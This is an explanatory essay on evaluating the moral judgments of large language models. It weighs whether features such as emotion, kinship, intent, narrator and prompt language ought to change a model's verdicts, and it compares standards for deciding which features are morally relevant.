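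Saim and Jiang's edits fall between the other two. They used GPT-5.1 to add a positive or negative emotion to 4,678 short situations on which public opinion was divided. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Qwen3 8B's ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one. Ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less.

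Saim and Jiang intended these emotions to carry no information about the act, but one of their templates begins "Out of [emotion]", which states a motive. A parent who cuts off a teenager's internet access out of anger has a different reason from one who does it out of love. Two results that Saim and Jiang found surprising fit this reading. Remorse made models judge acts more acceptable, perhaps because it suggests that the person takes the objection seriously, and relief made them judge acts less acceptable. But people's judgments did not shift systematically under the same kinds of edits, so they apparently did not treat the emotion as relevant.

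A second experiment found a failure that counts as one on any view of emotion. It used sets of four claims about what someone deserves, two reasonable and two unreasonable, and added the same emotion to all four. In one set, a woman expects her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, or because she cheated on him. Whatever joy or fear reveals about her, it can't make the second claim more reasonable than the first. But adding the emotion reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20% of cases.

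### Kinship

Sauter and Schirmer give the example of a law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but might do it for their own child. Impartialists reply that the illness is just as bad for the stranger. William Godwin argued in 1793 that one should save Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings benefited thousands, from a fire rather than a chambermaid, even if the maid was one's own mother. Partialists find this monstrous. Bernard Williams imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife, and wrote that the man has "one thought too many" if he first has to check that morality permits him to prefer her.

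In practice the two sides are closer than these examples suggest. Many impartialists allow parents to favour their own children, because children do better when particular adults are responsible for them. Most partialists set limits, so a mother may spend her savings on her son but may not acquit him if she is the judge. It also matters who is put at risk or harmed, since taking a risk oneself to save one's family is easier to defend than killing someone else to save them. Partialists may therefore disagree about whether changing "hostages" to "your family" in the kidnapping case should change the verdict.

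If the relevance of kinship depends on a person's role, it may depend on a model's role too. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal AI system might need to respond less to context and a personal assistant more, and they showed that developers can adjust this. They took the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B on each edited case, subtracted its state on the base case, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to cases where the verdict had moved further towards breaking the rule. Adding this average to the model's internal state while it answered new cases increased the effect of the edits, and subtracting it removed or reversed the effect. The intervention lowered the model's scores on general tests of ability by one to three percentage points.

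Sauter and Schirmer treat how sensitive a model should be as an open question and set out three positions. A model could decline to judge dilemmas, keep strictly to rules, or weigh circumstances as people do. The third position leaves open which people the model should resemble.

### Acts, omissions and intentions

Cheung and colleagues found that models preferred doing nothing to acting, and called this preference "omission bias". Calling it a bias assumes that harming someone is no worse than allowing the same harm. Consequentialists can defend that assumption by pointing out that the victim loses as much either way. Their opponents reply that if doing and allowing harm were equally bad, a person who spent money on a holiday instead of on medicine for strangers would be comparable to a killer. They also argue, as Warren Quinn did, that people would then have too little say over what others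 may do to them.

Most of the models also leaned towards "no" regardless of the question's wording, and no theory of acts and omissions justifies that.

Intent seems more clearly relevant, but Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon deny that it settles whether an act is permissible. Thomson imagined a pilot in a just war who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. She thought the answer depends on facts about the factory, the hospital and the war, and that it would be absurd to tell him it depends on whether he would intend the children's deaths or merely foresee them. Scanlon distinguishes the question of what a person may do from the question of how well they decided, and thinks people go wrong when they let the answer to the second determine the answer to the first.

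Those who think intent matters to permissibility also cite examples of discrimination. An employer may reject a Jewish applicant for lacking a qualification but not for being Jewish, even if the applicant lacks the qualification and would receive the same letter either way. In the second case, the employer's reason seems to make the rejection impermissible. Scanlon can accept some such cases, because an agent's reasons affect what the act expresses to other people, but he doesn't think they show that intent matters to permissibility in general.

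If Sam asks "May I open this envelope?", "Only if you aren't curious" is an odd reply. His curiosity bears more plainly on his character than on whether he may open it, so researchers can avoid most of the dispute about intent by testing it with questions about blame or character. If a model's verdicts about permissibility don't change with intent, they may be consistent with Thomson's view, but very few people would defend verdicts about blame that don't change with intent either.

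### The narrator and the language

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* describes a change of narrator as preserving the content of a dispute, but also as a "pragmatic cue" that can change the social context a model infers. These descriptions are compatible if a feature can be relevant in two ways. Once we know what happened, who tells the story has no bearing on who was at fault. But it may be evidence about what happened, because people leave out facts that embarrass them.

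Part of the argument for ignoring the narrator is that it is unfair for people who present themselves skilfully to get better verdicts. The argument for considering the narrator is that a careful reader trusts an interested party less than a neutral one. A researcher could test whether an allowance for the narrator's bias fully explains a difference in verdicts by adding a sentence to both versions stating that everyone involved accepts the account as complete. If it does, the difference should disappear.

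The language of a prompt raises a similar problem. Conventions differ between places and can change what an act means. Where flatmates routinely open each other's post, Sam has some reason to assume that his flatmate doesn't mind. A question in Hindi may suggest that Indian conventions apply, but this is weak evidence, because Hindi speakers live in many countries and a bilingual user may describe the same event in either language. Conventions also probably don't settle every case, since cruelty is wrong even where most people approve of it.

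Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested whether models adapt their verdicts to the language. They gave 13 open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters the same kinds of moral question in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The researchers machine-translated three sets of questions, two from English and one from Chinese. A fourth set, UniMoral, exists in all six languages, and the correct answer in each language is the one given by a majority of the people who judged the case in that language. The table shows how well the models' answers matched those people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

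| Language | Match with local majority on UniMoral |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

If the models used language as a cue for whose norms to apply, their Hindi verdicts should match Hindi speakers' verdicts about as well as their English verdicts match English speakers', but the gap between the two levels of agreement is very large. Even on the questions from China, which Chinese annotators had labelled, the models did slightly better in English than in Chinese, and they did best in Russian.

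The verdicts vary with language but don't follow local opinion, so the variation is hard to defend as respect for local norms. The cause may be that the models are worse at Hindi. MINT Research summarises earlier work in which ChatGPT and Llama 2 did no better than chance in Hindi on a standard test of moral reasoning. Farid and colleagues also classified the explanations given by one model, Qwen3.5 27B, which appealed mostly to outcomes in five languages and mostly to duty in Hindi. Some researchers have found a similar pattern in South Asian moral thinking, but the models' poor match with Hindi speakers' verdicts is a reason to give the resemblance little weight.

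A researcher could separate the effect of local norms from that of language by varying the two independently. For example, the prompt could say that Sam lives in Delhi or Dublin, and it could be written in Hindi or English. If a model's verdicts follow local conventions, they should vary with the city in both languages. Once the prompt states the city, its language is little further reason for a different verdict.

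### Asking people

Researchers in this field most often settle moral disputes by asking people and adopting the majority's answer. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluation papers from 2020 to 2025, and 52 of them compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, often crowd workers' answers. Only 28 measured consistency, and 10 checked whether verdicts fell within an acceptable range.

A majority can identify relevant features only if most people are right about them, and sometimes they are not. In a town where most people think that stealing from an immigrant is less serious than stealing from a native, a majority would count the victim's nationality as relevant. An unprejudiced model would then fail the sensitivity condition.

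Snoswell and colleagues add an objection that applies even when no one is prejudiced. Different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and the combined judgments can be inconsistent even when each person's judgments are consistent. Suppose three people agree that Sam did wrong only if both the letter was private and it is wrong to open a private letter without permission.

| | Was the letter private? | Is opening a private letter without permission wrong? | Did Sam do wrong? |
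|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two grounds for condemning Sam, and a majority also clears him. A model that copied the majority on every question would contradict itself.

A researcher who uses an online survey to compare a model with people may also be comparing it with other models. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of online survey responses may be fraudulent or otherwise compromised, and one study in which up to 45% of submissions involved language models.

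Appealing to experts instead does not settle which contested features are relevant, because philosophers developed both sides of the disputes over partiality and omissions. There is also little evidence that their training in ethics makes them better at recognising relevant features in ordinary cases. In the 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues, raters did not prefer philosophers' answers to the public's. Experts are most useful for checking cases where nobody expects disagreement, such as the irrelevant details in MORPH-1K.

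Annotators who don't know the hypothesis can check minimal pairs for accidental differences and rate the relevance of features before anyone has seen the model's answers. Rating relevance in advance stops a researcher from reclassifying an edit afterwards to suit the results. But blinding the annotators protects only against the researcher's expectations, not against prejudices the annotators share. It also can't show who is right if half of them think kinship matters and half don't.

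### Relying on theories

A researcher could instead count a feature as relevant only if it is relevant under all the main moral theories, and as irrelevant only if it is irrelevant under all of them. Consequentialists, Kantians and virtue ethicists can agree that whether Sam may open the letter depends on his flatmate's informed request and not on the weather. They give different reasons, but the test only requires that they agree on which features are relevant.

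Classifying features by where moral theories agree assumes that the theories don't share a mistake. For centuries most Western moral philosophers gave animals' suffering little or no weight, so a test based on their agreement would have classified a horse's suffering as irrelevant. The method also leaves kinship, omissions and intent unclassified because the theories disagree about them. This is honest, but users' questions are often about these features.

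Another option is to name a theory and test the model against it. If the model is told to judge as an act utilitarian would, a family tie should matter only through its effect on people's welfare, whether or not utilitarianism is true. *MoReBench* includes 150 examples that test reasoning under five ethical frameworks, and models did better with some frameworks, such as act utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, than with others. One limitation is that theories don't always give definite answers, so two virtue ethicists could disagree about whether a generous person would smuggle the medicine. Another is that a model could apply a theory accurately and still judge badly, just as a lawyer can accurately apply an unjust law.

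Institutions often set standards through explicit rules. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that emotional stories had almost no effect on eight models' decisions in tasks governed by such rules. When the models answered in ordinary prose, the stories changed the outcome by −0.8 percentage points (confidence interval −4.2 to +2.8). Seven of the eight readily reversed their decisions when a one-line instruction reversed the rule, so they were not simply ignoring everything after the original rule. If a rule lists the grounds for a decision, an applicant's moving story is irrelevant to applying it. The story may still be a good reason to change the rule or allow an exception, but the experiment doesn't test whether a model would recognise that.

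### The model's own principles

The last standard is the model's own answer about which features are relevant. A researcher can ask the model whether family ties should affect a verdict, then check whether they affect its verdicts. This avoids relying on anyone else's list of relevant features, but it works only if the model's answer is stable across wordings.

A model can pass this check with bad principles. For example, one model's stated principle might be that poor tenants are entitled to less privacy, and its verdicts might follow that principle. Another's might be that all tenants are entitled to equal privacy, but its verdicts might be slightly harsher on poor tenants. Only the first model is consistent, but the second is clearly the better judge.

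A researcher could also decide which features are relevant by using the principles developers write for their models, such as Anthropic's guidance to Claude on weighing harm. *Governing AI through character* criticises such documents for turning varied moral views into portable principles, labels and ordered lists. It argues that Anthropic's own judgments often enter earlier, through the choice of principles, prompts and thresholds. Testing whether a model follows its developer's document is useful, but it doesn't show whether the document's principles are right.

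Since each standard can be mistaken, a researcher may do best to use them to correct one another. Philosophers call this kind of method reflective equilibrium. One compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit. For example, someone might start with the principle that only outcomes matter, notice that it makes a broken promise irrelevant, and give up the principle. *Limitations of Computational Morality* counts it as an advantage that the method requires no prior normative stance, so people with different commitments can use it together. But it also warns against turning the method into an algorithm without first analysing the moral concepts involved. The method can improve a list of relevant features, but two careful people may still end with different lists.

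### Reasonable disagreement

Snoswell and colleagues recommend giving up the search for a single correct answer in most hard cases. Following John Rawls, they hold that reasonable people can disagree about many moral questions, and they apply to models the standards that citizens of a plural society apply to each other. A model should give verdicts within an acceptable range, have adequate reasons for them, treat morally similar cases consistently, and make only reasonable mistakes.

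Judging consistency across "morally similar" cases also requires deciding which features are relevant, so this proposal doesn't remove the circularity. It makes the decision easier, though, because people can agree that a view is reasonable without sharing it. Features can then be sorted into three groups: those that every reasonable view counts as relevant, those that no reasonable view does, and those on which reasonable views differ. Kinship belongs to the third group, at least when favouring a relative doesn't seriously harm anyone else, so a model could respond to it or ignore it without failing.

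Haas and colleagues think no clever test can solve the challenge of pluralism. According to UAB Reporter, they suggest that developing evaluations for particular cultures may take a global initiative. Such evaluations would help with conventions about post or hospitality, but less with disagreement within a culture. A test that faithfully reproduced a culture's norms would also reproduce its prejudices.

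Researchers can find errors in a model's verdicts without deciding whether a contested feature is morally relevant, by testing whether the model treats the feature consistently. A model that permits Sam to break a promise to help his sister should also permit Tom to break a similar promise to help his. Neither partialists nor impartialists would defend a model that permits the user to favour family but condemns the user's opponent for doing the same. A model may treat causing harm as worse than allowing it, but it should do so however the question is worded.

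### The uncontested core

Some findings can be interpreted without a list of morally relevant features. Renaming "Case 1" as "(A)" or reversing the order of two options does not change the act, the people or the consequences. If such an edit changes a model's verdict from "wrong" to "permissible", people with very different moral views can agree that at least one of the verdicts is false.

The results on labels in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* don't depend on settling whether kinship, intent and emotion are morally relevant. Close calls and chance may explain some of the verdict changes, but neither explanation depends on which features are relevant.

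Changing the weather is slightly different because it changes the situation, so the researcher does need a moral premise, namely that rain has no bearing on whether Sam may open his flatmate's letter. This premise is far more certain than any verdict on the case, and someone who rejected it would have to explain how rain could affect the flatmate's privacy. But it holds only for cases like this one. If Sam had locked his flatmate out instead of opening her post, the rain would make his act worse, so researchers have to check even the features on the list that seem most clearly irrelevant against each case they edit.
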